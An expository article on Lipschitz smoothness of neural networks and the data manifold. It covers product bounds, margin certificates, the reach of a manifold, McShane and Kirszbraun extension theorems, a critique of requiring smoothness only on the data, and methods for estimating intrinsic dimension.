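# Lipschitz smoothness on the data manifold and what the manifold hypothesis justifies

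## What are a Lipschitz constant and a data manifold?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel and gives a score for each class. A function is Lipschitz continuous if, when its input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Without a useful limit of this kind, a change to an image too slight for the eye to notice can alter a classifier's answer.

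Only a tiny fraction of possible inputs ever occur. A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the *ambient space*, and nearly every point in it looks like television static. Recognisable pictures occupy a very small part of this space, and according to the *manifold hypothesis*, that part is thin and has few dimensions, like a thread hanging in a room. A network might therefore need to vary slowly over the whole ambient space, only on the data, or on and near the data. Distinguishing these requirements takes definitions from analysis and geometry.

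### The Lipschitz constant

Write ‖u − v‖ for the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. A function f is Lipschitz on a set of inputs if there is a number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

for every pair u, v in the set. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f *on that set*, and the last three words matter. The function x² has constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and constant 20 on the interval from −10 to 10. On the whole line it has none, because it keeps getting steeper. When the set is the whole ambient space, L is the *ambient Lipschitz constant*. When the set is a small ball around one input x, L is the local constant at x.

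Language models provide an example of the difference. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), reports that dot-product attention, the operation a transformer uses to weigh the parts of its input against one another, has no finite ambient constant because its steepness grows with the size of the input. It does have a finite constant on any ball of finite radius.

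For a smooth function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm, or length, of the gradient. The gradient is the vector of slopes, and its norm at a point is the steepest slope there. Along a straight line from u to v, each small step changes the output by at most the steepest slope there times the step's length, so the total change is at most the largest gradient norm times ‖u − v‖. No smaller constant works, because close to the steepest point the ratio of output change to distance can be arbitrarily close to that norm. For a function with several outputs, the matrix of all the slopes replaces the gradient, and the largest factor by which it stretches a vector replaces the norm. Many networks have kinks, where no slope exists. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) handles these with Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz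 function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of volume zero.

The argument requires the set to be convex, as Luo and colleagues note, so that the straight line from u to v stays inside it. The whole ambient space is convex, but a curved set of data is not, and on such a set the steepest slope can be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant.

### The product bound

A standard feedforward network alternates linear maps (multiplication by a matrix, plus a fixed shift) with simple non-linear functions. The commonest of these, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two points further apart. A matrix W stretches distances by at most its *spectral norm* ‖W‖₂, the factor by which it lengthens the vector that it lengthens most. If one layer can enlarge a difference at most 3 times and the next at most 5 times, the two in succession can enlarge it at most 15 times. For K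 layers this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) derived this bound and computed the factors for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The eight factors range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 790,000.

The bound takes little compute and is never too low, but it is usually far too high. It is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer stretches horizontal differences tenfold and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, the product bound is 100 but the true constant is 1, because the second layer undoes the first.

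How much the product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant depends on the network. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network on a problem with only two input dimensions, so that they could search a grid for the steepest point. The steepest slope they found was about 17, while the product bound was 19,248. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) cites overestimates from a factor of 10² to more than 10²⁰.

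Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, report an even wider gap. For ResNet50, a fifty-layer classifier, the product bound exceeded the steepest slope at any of 200,000 photographs by about 40 orders of magnitude. In ResNet18, a smaller network of the same kind, they took the 1,000 photographs with the steepest slopes and measured slopes at a million blends of them. The slopes at the blends were larger overall, but by less than a factor of two. Blends still cover only a small part of the ambient space, so some of the gap could in principle come from steeper slopes elsewhere. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they could sample the whole input square. The steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 anywhere in the square, while the product bound was 389, so the looseness of the bound explains nearly all of the gap in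 that case. ResNet50's input has 150,528 dimensions, too many to sample this way.

### The margin certificate

A Lipschitz constant turns into a guarantee by one line of algebra. Suppose a classifier computes a single score f and answers "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. At the input x the score is m > 0. Now change the input by δ. The score can fall by at most L‖δ‖, so

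f(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/L. With m = 2 and L = 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the answer, whatever its direction and however clever its author. (For a negative score, put its absolute value in place of m.)

With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class and picks the highest. The margin m is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and an attacker can lower the correct class's score while raising the runner-up's. If the list of scores moves by a length s, the difference between two of them can change by as much as √2·s, when one falls by s/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. The safe distance therefore shrinks to m/(√2·L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With m = 2 and L = 4 as before, the safe distance is about 0.35.

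The derivation compares x only with points in a ball around it, so a local constant is enough, however steep the function is elsewhere in the ambient space. If L is valid on the ball of radius r around x, the two-class answer stays the same out to a distance of r or m/L, whichever is smaller.

The certified radius also depends on the value of L that one can prove. With AlexNet's 790,000 in place of 4, the multi-class radius drops below two millionths. Szegedy and colleagues made clear that a large bound does not prove that harmful small changes exist, although a small bound rules them out. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to find out why the certified radius falls short of the smallest harmful change in a small network with ordinary training. Their computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant. The global constant was only 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest harmful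 change they found was 1.82 times the radius that the local constant would certify. These ratios are rough because both constants came from the largest gradients they could find, so the true constants may be higher.

Such harmful changes produce *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who altered photographs so that AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the usual 255 steps. Explanations differ; *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour. *Robust accuracy* at radius ε is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change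 of length up to ε. Because computing it is NP-hard in general, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses *certified* robust accuracy, the share of inputs whose margin exceeds √2·L·ε, which is never higher than the robust accuracy. A common choice of ε is 36/255, or about 0.14, for which a network with L = 1 needs a margin of about 0.2. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of this length can shift one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 of them by about two thirds of a step each.

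### The data manifold

The *support* of a data distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. A *manifold* of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space up close, as a circle looks like a line. When the support is a smooth manifold, or a union of several, and d is lower than the dimension D of the ambient space, the support is called the *data manifold*. Its *intrinsic dimension* d is the number of independent directions along the manifold, and its *codimension* D − d is the number of independent directions perpendicular to it.

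For a circle of radius R in the plane, D = 2, d = 1 and the codimension is 1. At each point, the *tangent* direction runs along the circle, and the *normal* direction points towards the centre or away from it. Two opposite points are 2R apart in a straight line and πR apart *along the manifold*. The *tube* of radius r around the circle is the set of all points within distance r of it. For small r, this is a ring of width 2r.

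The *reach* of a manifold, written τ, is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. For a circle of radius R, every point of the plane has one nearest point on the circle except the centre, which is equally near to all points of the circle. The centre is at distance R from the circle, so τ = R. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which τ is the smallest value of ‖p − q‖²/(2h) over all pairs of points p and q on the manifold, where h is the distance from q to the tangent space at p (for the circle, the tangent line). For two points of the circle separated by an angle θ, ‖p − q‖² is 2R²(1 − cos θ) and h is R(1 − cos θ), so the ratio is R for every pair. In a tube whose radius is less than τ, each point is uniquely described by its nearest point on the manifold and a displacement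 in a normal direction.

A narrow gap between two parts of a manifold can limit its reach, just as curvature can. Suppose we cut a small piece out of a circle of radius 1, leaving a straight-line gap of 0.1 between the ends. The curve bends no more sharply than before, but its reach drops from 1 to 0.05, because the point midway across the gap now has two nearest points on the curve. Two constants that are easy to confuse also differ on this curve. Let f be the distance travelled along the curve from one end. Its slope along the curve is 1 everywhere, so its *manifold Lipschitz constant*, which uses distance along the manifold, is 1. Its *Lipschitz constant on the support*, which uses straight-line distance, is about 62, because the values of f at the two ends differ by about 6.18 while the ends are only 0.1 apart.

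The manifold constant is at most the constant on the support, because a path along the manifold is never shorter than the straight line between its endpoints. The constant on the support is at most the ambient constant, which covers more pairs of points. If the manifold consists of separate pieces, no path joins them, so the manifold constant does not limit how much f changes from one piece to another.

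Images of a single object as it turns and moves form a manifold like the circle, but with more dimensions. Koulakis and Seibold work with dSprites, a set of 64-by-64 greyscale pictures in which a square, an ellipse or a heart varies in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each shape gives one piece with d = 4 in an ambient space with D = 4,096, so the codimension is 4,092. Orientation wraps around like the circle, while size and the two position coordinates each vary between two limits. Moving the heart slightly to the right brightens one edge and darkens the other, and this pattern of pixel changes is a tangent direction. Adding speckle to the background moves the picture off the manifold. Koulakis and Seibold also extended COIL-20, a collection of photographs of 20 objects, to get 20 pieces with d = 3. The smoothness is partly an idealisation, since a shape with hard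 pixel edges changes in jumps as it moves, and they had to redraw dSprites with softer edges to measure its geometry well.

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of distance along such a set. Suppose a white heart covers 400 pixels of a black picture and only its position varies. Any two placements that do not overlap differ in 800 pixels, so they are √800 ≈ 28 apart whether the hearts are side by side or in opposite corners. The distance along the manifold keeps growing as the heart moves farther. The point halfway between two such placements is a picture of two grey hearts, which is not in the set. The set is therefore not convex, and a function's slopes along the set do not determine its Lipschitz constant there.

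### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is that natural high-dimensional data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. The word "near" is needed because a little noise in every pixel can thicken the support until it has the full dimension D, and the manifold is then the core of a tube that holds the data. The usual reason given for the hypothesis is that a few physical causes produce many measurements. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives as examples pictures of solid objects under changing light and camera position, and the phonemes of speech.

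The idea grew out of methods for compressing data. The classical method, principal component analysis, fits a flat subspace and so works badly on curved data. Fefferman and colleagues trace one line of work from principal curves and surfaces, which bend to follow the data, to local linear embedding, which pieces together small flat neighbourhoods. Methods in another line estimate distances along the manifold, then look for a low-dimensional map that preserves them. Both lines became known as manifold learning. Koulakis and Seibold credit the hypothesis to a 2005 technical report by Cayton on manifold-learning algorithms, though the methods had relied on the assumption before then.

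Stated loosely, the manifold hypothesis is true of any finite dataset, because a curve is a manifold of dimension 1, and a long enough curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. Fefferman and colleagues set out to test a stricter version that fixes four numbers, d, V, τ and ε, in advance. It requires a manifold of dimension d, with volume at most V and reach at least τ, such that the mean squared distance from the data to the manifold is at most ε. The limit on volume keeps the manifold from filling the space, and the limit on reach keeps it from folding back too close to itself.

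## Why should a network need to be smooth only on its data?

If the manifold hypothesis holds, a limit on the ambient Lipschitz constant mostly constrains a network's behavior on inputs that no camera or microphone will ever produce. That looks wasteful, and several groups have proposed requiring smoothness only where the data lie. Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) argue in *MaxGain* that because images and audio lie near a low-dimensional manifold, a network will only receive inputs from a limited set, and training "need only ensure that the network is Lipschitz continuous" on that set.

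### The argument in four steps

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every input that the network receives comes from the support of the data distribution.
2. Nobody, therefore, ever observes how the network behaves anywhere else.
3. A limit on the ambient Lipschitz constant makes the network smooth elsewhere all the same, and this uses up capacity, meaning the network's limited ability to fit complicated functions.
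4. Training can therefore drop the limit everywhere except on the support, losing nothing and perhaps gaining accuracy.

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) argue for premise 3 in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. They say that a smoothness constraint on the whole space restricts the function needlessly, especially when the inputs lie on a small manifold, as natural images do. In *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to networks built to be smooth everywhere.

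Premise 2 is hardly in doubt for training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and each 32-by-32 image has 3,072 colour values. Splitting the range of each value in two divides the ambient space into 2^3,072 cells, but 50,000 images are too few to put one in every cell of even a 16-dimensional space. Jin and Rinard (2020) make a similar rough calculation for CIFAR-10 in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*.

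Premise 1 is about who or what supplies the inputs once the network is in use. Premise 3 is a mathematical claim, and it is mostly wrong. Before testing it, we need to clarify the conclusion, because "Lipschitz on the support" can mean at least three things.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The most literal reading requires the network f to have a Lipschitz constant of at most L on the support of the data distribution, with distances measured in a straight line. Gouk and colleagues have this reading in mind.

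The along-manifold reading, which Cerviño and colleagues prefer, instead limits the manifold Lipschitz constant to L. The distance between two data points x and y is then d_M(x, y), the length of the shortest path between them that stays in the manifold M. For a differentiable function, this means the slope in every tangent direction is at most L.

The tube reading includes points that are not data. It requires f to be L-Lipschitz on every ball of radius r around a data point, and the tube of radius r is the union of these balls. Jin and Rinard use it because they want a classifier whose answer stays the same under any change of size up to ε, and such a change can lead to any point within ε of the input. They note that smoothness on the manifold does not give this stability. One reason is that the usual measure of smoothness averages squared slopes over the manifold, whereas stability depends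 on the worst point near a single input. Replacing the average with a maximum would fix this, but it would still not limit slopes in directions that lead away from the manifold.

Noise is another reason to consider a tube around the manifold, so *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) assumes only that the inputs lie within some distance δ of a manifold.

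### Straight across or along the manifold

Distance travelled along the earlier circular arc, which has length 6.18 and ends 0.1 apart, is a function with a manifold constant of 1 and a straight-line constant of about 62. The function therefore satisfies a limit of L = 1 if distance between inputs is measured along the manifold, but not if it is measured in a straight line, because the outputs at the two ends could then differ by at most 0.1.

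Whether the steep jump is a fault depends on the task. Cerviño and colleagues use a toy problem in which two classes form half-moons in the plane, each with one labelled point and 200 unlabelled points. Limiting slopes along the manifold spreads each label along its own moon and lets the network's output change across the gap, as the task requires. In their experiment, this limit handled closely spaced moons better than a penalty on the average slope, which failed to separate them.

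The drawback is that a change of 0.1 to the input can move it from one end of the arc to the other, and the along-manifold constant does not reflect how close the ends are in a straight line. *Enhanced Expressive Power and Fast Training of Neural Networks by Random Projections* (2018) suggests that straight-line distance may be the natural distance for input data in practice. That seems right for sensor noise and attackers, since both add small amounts to pixel values. For an object turning in front of a camera, distance along the manifold is more natural.

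For nearby points the choice matters little, provided that the manifold has a positive reach τ. If M is a closed set with that reach and ‖x − y‖ < 2τ, then

d_M(x, y) ≤ 2τ·arcsin(‖x − y‖ / 2τ).

The right-hand side is the length of the shorter arc between two points the same distance apart on a circle of radius τ, so the bound is exact on such a circle. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard, 2022) gives the stronger result that the reach is the largest τ for which the inequality holds for all such pairs.

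Two points a straight-line distance τ apart are at most 1.05τ apart along the manifold. As the straight-line distance approaches 2τ, the ratio of the distance along the manifold to the straight-line distance can rise to at most π/2, or about 1.57. So a function with Lipschitz constant L along the manifold has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1.57L in straight-line distance, over all pairs of points closer than 2τ.

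The formula does not apply to points 2τ or more apart. For these, the best general bound on the ratio is ℓ/(2τ), where ℓ is the greatest distance along the manifold between any two of its points. The arc attains this bound. With τ = 0.05, its ends are exactly 2τ apart, so they just miss the condition. If the formula did apply, the ends would be at most 0.157 apart along the arc, but they are 6.18 apart.

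If M consists of separate pieces, any two of them are at least 2τ apart, because the point halfway across the narrowest gap has two nearest points on M. The formula therefore never applies to two points on different pieces.

Under the tube reading, the required Lipschitz constant L also jumps when the tube's radius equals the reach. If the tube around the arc has radius 0.04 and each point in it takes the function's value at the nearest point of the arc, the slope is steepest on the inner edge, where it reaches 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04. At a radius of 0.05, which is the reach, the balls around the two ends touch in the middle of the gap. The function then has to change by 6.18 within a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 62.

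### Extending a smooth function off the data

Premise 3 implies that some functions are smooth on the data but cannot be equally smooth elsewhere. A theorem from the 1930s rules out such functions under the straight-line reading.

Suppose that f has a single output and is L-Lipschitz on M in straight-line distance. For any point x of the ambient space, in M or not, define

F(x) = inf over y in M of [ f(y) + L‖x − y‖ ],

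where inf means the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach from above if none is smallest. One can picture a cone standing on each data point y, with its tip at height f(y) and its sides rising at slope L in all directions. F is the lower surface of all these cones.

F agrees with f on the data. If x is in M, choosing y = x gives f(x), and no other y in M gives a smaller value, because the Lipschitz condition on M implies f(y) + L‖x − y‖ ≥ f(x).

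F is also L-Lipschitz everywhere. Moving from x to x′ changes the height of each cone by at most L‖x − x′‖, so their infimum also changes by at most that much. *Metric Geometry of Finite Subset Spaces* (2020) states this step as a lemma that the infimum of a family of c-Lipschitz functions is c-Lipschitz. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of M, or even on measuring distance in a straight line. Gutev (2026), in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*, states the theorem for any metric space and credits it to McShane and Whitney.

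Downward-opening cones give another extension, the supremum over y of f(y) − L‖x − y‖, and every L-Lipschitz extension lies between the two. For example, suppose the data are two points on a line, with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, and L = 1. At x = 1, the upper extension is min(0 + 1, 1 + 1) = 1 and the lower is max(0 − 1, 1 − 1) = 0, so an L-Lipschitz extension can take any value from 0 to 1.

Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, take the midpoint, which is 0.5 in this example and is also L-Lipschitz everywhere. They build it as a ReLU network whose depth grows like log N and whose number of nonzero weights grows in proportion to N, where N is the number of training examples. The construction works when distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate differences, rather than straight-line length. When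 labels are noisy, they first average the labels of neighbouring examples, because a function that fits every noisy label exactly reproduces the noise.

Most classifiers have several outputs. McShane's formula can extend each output separately, but the combined function can then have a larger Lipschitz constant. For n outputs, Gutev derives a constant of up to √n·L, which is more than three times L for ten classes. Kirszbraun's theorem avoids this increase, because it guarantees that any function with constant L from any subset of one Euclidean space into another Euclidean space extends to the whole space with the same L.

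The proof extends f one point at a time. The output at a new point p must lie within L‖p − x‖ of f(x) for every x in A, so the balls defined by these conditions must have a point in common. The hard part is showing that they always do when distances between inputs and between outputs are both straight-line distances.

With other distances, a map may not extend with the same constant. Gutev gives an example in which the distance between inputs is their largest coordinate difference. The points (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are then all 2 apart, and the origin is at distance 1 from each. A map that sends the three points to the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2, measured by ordinary Euclidean distance, has constant 1. To keep that constant, the origin's output would have to be within 1 of every corner, but every point of the plane is at least 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 from some corner. The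 example matters a little for images, because many attacks limit the largest change to any pixel. McShane's theorem still covers the lead of one class over another under that distance, since the lead is a single number.

### Does smoothness elsewhere use up capacity?

By these theorems, any function on the support that is Lipschitz in straight-line distance extends to the whole ambient space with the same constant. Requiring this smoothness only on the data therefore allows no new outputs there, so premise 3 is false as a claim about functions.

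It is stronger under the along-manifold reading. The arc function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 along the manifold, but any extension to the plane has a constant of at least 62, so it violates an ambient limit of 1. The limit excludes the function because the ambient constant uses the straight-line distance across the gap between two data points, not because of any smoothness requirement where there are no data.

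A defender of premise 3 can reply that networks are not arbitrary functions. Networks of a fixed size might be able to match f on the data but unable to represent any smooth extension of it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that for a broad class of data distributions, a network with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy labels closely and have a small Lipschitz constant, even where a smooth function through all the points exists. But their key inequality involves only a function's values on the data, so by McShane's theorem it holds equally for a function that is smooth only on the support. The extra parameters are therefore needed for smoothness on the data, and the result is no evidence that smoothness away from the data requires more.

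Rosca and colleagues offer an experiment for premise 3 that also uses two half-moons. They trained a small network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, enforced layer by layer over the whole plane, and its accuracy dropped severely. A network with a penalty on steep slopes near the training points had no such drop. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the penalty applied only near the data and was also much weaker than the constraint, as their measurements of the layers confirm. They also report that the layer-by-layer method fitted the data much better when they raised the limit to 10 or enlarged the scale of the data, even though the constraint still covered the whole plane. Accuracy seems to have dropped because a limit of 1 was too low for moons that close together.

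For classification, even a Lipschitz constant of 1 is less restrictive than it seems. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions. They also prove that any two-class classifier whose class regions on the data are closed sets agrees in sign with some function that is 1-Lipschitz on the whole space. For two moons A and B, one such function is half the distance to B minus half the distance to A. It is positive on A and negative on B, and it is 1-Lipschitz because each distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so half their difference does too.

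As a practical test, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy, which requires memorizing nearly all the random labels. They blame the poor reputation of such networks partly on the training loss. A 1-Lipschitz function can only give small scores where classes are close together, and the standard loss, with its default scaling, treats small scores as near-guesses. With the scale adjusted, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10.

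Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that regression is different, because the task fixes the output values and dividing them by a constant would make them wrong. An L-Lipschitz network cannot match a target that changes at a rate greater than L, but neither can a network that is L-Lipschitz only on the support, so regression does not support premise 3 either.

A practical objection to the usual way of enforcing a global limit still holds. People usually bound each layer, but the product of the layer bounds can far exceed the network's true constant, so a network held to a product of 1 may be much flatter than intended. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), which uses limits of this kind to train models for walking robots, calls them conservative for that reason. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) instead trains with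 provably tighter bounds for the region around each input. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) accepts that global bounds on ordinary networks are prohibitively large, but argues that this disadvantage may vanish if training aims for a small global constant from the start.

### What the limit changes off the data

The two limits allow the same outputs on the data but differ in what they allow elsewhere. At a distance s from the nearest data point, a function with ambient constant L must stay within Ls of its value at that data point, while a function that is L-Lipschitz only on the support can take any value. Training then picks one function from this second, larger set, and the data do not determine which.

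Let the data fill the horizontal axis of a plane, so that every input has the form (x, 0), and let a classifier answer "yes" when the score

f(x, z) = x + 100z

is positive. On the data, f is just x. Its slope there is 1, and because the axis is straight, the straight-line constant on the support and the along-manifold constant are both 1. In the plane, the steepest slope is √(1² + 100²), or about 100.

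The score at x = 1 is 1, so the margin certificate with the constant from the data gives a safe distance of 1/1 = 1. This distance is correct for movements along the axis, but a shift of just over 0.01 straight down flips the answer, because the score at (1, −0.011) is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. The certified distance is too large by a factor of about 100 because the certificate needs a constant that is valid on a ball around the input, and the ball contains points off the axis. The tube reading requires exactly this constant, which is about 100 for any tube, however thin.

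McShane's formula with L = 1 gives F(x, z) = x for these data, and the lower extension gives the same function. Limiting the ambient constant to 1 would therefore force the network to ignore z. Limiting the constant only on the support permits x + cz for every number c. The training examples do not determine c, because z is zero in all of them, so changing c does not change the network's outputs on them or the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would leave c at its initial value.

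Training can shrink c if the data have some thickness. With heights between −0.05 and 0.05, the term 100z would range from −5 to 5 and spoil the fit, so training would reduce c. With heights of at most 0.0001, the term changes any score by at most 0.01, so training would do little to shrink c. How well noisy data protect the network therefore depends on how thick the data are compared with the changes the network must withstand.

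In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images while a critic learns to score real images above generated ones. Some versions require the critic to be 1-Lipschitz so that its scores measure a distance between the real and generated distributions. According to *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018), this distance requires the condition only between real and generated points, and imposing it everywhere does not change the optimum. But the generator learns from the critic's slope at each generated image, and that slope depends on nearby points that are neither real nor generated, so training the generator requires the full condition.

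An attacker also uses the network's values off the data. Premise 1 fails when someone else chooses the input, because that person need not draw it from the data distribution. Anyone can submit the point (1, −0.011), even though it has probability zero under that distribution. A scratched lens or a new model of camera can also break the premise, without ill intent. Premise 2 then fails for the network in use, though it remains true of its training, so the first person to observe the steep slope may be an attacker.

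We can repair the argument for an attacker who may change each input by at most ε. The possible inputs then fill the tube of radius ε around the support. Replacing the support with this tube makes premise 1 hold again, and the conclusion becomes the tube reading. The network still does not need to be smooth across most of the ambient space, but the requirement is much harder to satisfy from examples. At a typical dSprites picture, 4,092 of the 4,096 independent directions lead off the manifold, and the training pictures contain no example of a step in any of them.

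## Do images, sound and text lie near low-dimensional manifolds?

The images of each shape in dSprites form a four-dimensional piece, because a program draws each image from four numbers. Nobody has a similar set of numbers that determines each photograph, speech recording or text, so the manifold hypothesis needs evidence for these kinds of data. The hypothesis combines three claims that people often treat as one.

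The weakest form of the manifold hypothesis is that the data are concentrated, leaving nearly all of the ambient space empty. A stronger form is that the data have low dimension, so from a typical data point one can move in far fewer than D independent directions and still find data. The strongest is that the data form a smooth manifold, which looks flat up close everywhere and has a reach well above zero.

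Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. A cube with sides of 0.1 fills only 10^−4,096 of the unit cube in 4,096 dimensions, but it is still 4,096-dimensional. Two crossing lines have dimension 1 but are not a manifold, because the crossing does not look like a single line at any magnification. Their reach is zero, since some points arbitrarily close to the crossing are equally near to both lines.

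Nearly every point of the ambient space looks like static, which is good evidence that images are concentrated. It doesn't show that they are low-dimensional, because random points also hardly ever land in the small cube, which has the full dimension of the space. Finding the dimension requires measuring how the data spread out around individual points.

### Counting neighbours

Most estimators start from the fact that if points are scattered evenly over a flat d-dimensional patch, the number within distance r of a given point grows like r^d. Doubling the radius takes in twice as many points on a line and four times as many on a plane.

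Let T_j be the distance from a data point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Once we know T_k, each of the k − 1 closer neighbours lies within a fraction s of that distance with probability s^d. A short calculation then shows that the logarithm of T_k divided by a closer neighbour's distance is 1/d on average. Levina and Bickel built the standard likelihood method on this in 2004. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use it in this form, where d̂(x) is the estimate at x:

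d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T_1) + log(T_k/T_2) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})].

Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2. The natural logarithms of 2/1 and 2/1.5 are 0.69 and 0.29, so the estimate is 2/0.98, or about 2. If the distances are 1.8, 1.9 and 2 instead, the estimate is about 13, because in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away. Pope and colleagues average 1/d̂(x) over all the points in a dataset and take the inverse of that average.

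The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, needs only the ratio μ of the second neighbour's distance to the first's. By the same reasoning, μ exceeds a value t with probability t^−d. If F(μ) is the share of data points with a ratio of at most μ, then

d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

For example, if half the points have ratios above 1.15, then d = log 2 / log 1.15, which is about 5. In practice one fits a straight line to the ratios of all the points. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) points out that using so few neighbours helps because the manifold can bend only slightly between them.

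### Scale, noise and too few points

The measured dimension of real data depends on the scale of measurement. A thread looks one-dimensional from across a room but three-dimensional under a magnifying glass. Sensor noise similarly thickens the manifold of photographs. If noise typically shifts each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step out of 255, two noisy copies of the same scene are about 0.3 apart. Neighbourhoods smaller than this contain almost only noise, which has the full dimension D. Larger ones include the manifold's bends, which make some estimators overestimate the dimension and others underestimate it.

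Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators of intrinsic dimension on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere in a ten-dimensional space. All eight estimates rose as they added noise. In broader tests with noise, a larger sample did not improve the estimates. TwoNN, one of the best methods on clean data, was among the most sensitive to noise because it relies on the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours, where noise matters most.

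A shortage of data causes the opposite error in neighbour methods. Halving the radius of a neighbourhood leaves only one point in 2^d, so keeping the same number of neighbours takes 2^d times as much data. That is a factor of about 1,000 for d = 10 and 10³⁰ for d = 100. With a fixed dataset, the neighbourhoods must instead swell until they cover much of the manifold. They then run past its edges and around its bends, the number of points grows more slowly than r^d, and the estimate comes out too low. With 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere, the likelihood method gave 13.5 on average and TwoNN 15.9. (Finding the manifold itself, and not just its dimension, takes still more data.)

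### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates data by learning to remove noise from noisy examples. In doing so, it learns the *score*, the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that when the noise is small, the score near the manifold points almost exactly toward the closest point on it, so the score is nearly normal (perpendicular) to the manifold.

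If data fill the horizontal axis of a plane and we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the vertical part of the score at a height of 0.01 is −0.01/0.01², or −100. The horizontal part depends only on how the density of the data changes along the axis, and might be 1 or 2. Scores at many noisy copies of one data point therefore point almost straight up or down. This is one direction, so the codimension is 1 and the intrinsic dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. In D dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues compute the score at 4 × D noisy copies of a data point, count the independent directions in which the scores are large, and subtract that count from D.

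They compared this with the likelihood method, using 5 and 20 neighbours, mostly on data whose dimension they had set themselves.

| Data | True dimension | Likelihood method | Diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve winding through 100 dimensions | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Sphere | 50 | 34–36 | 51 |
| Synthetic images of soft blobs | 10 | 8.7–8.9 | 12 |
| Synthetic images of soft blobs | 20 | 15.8–16.3 | 21 |
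| Synthetic images of soft blobs | 100 | 35–40 | 98 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | unknown | 13–14 | 152 |

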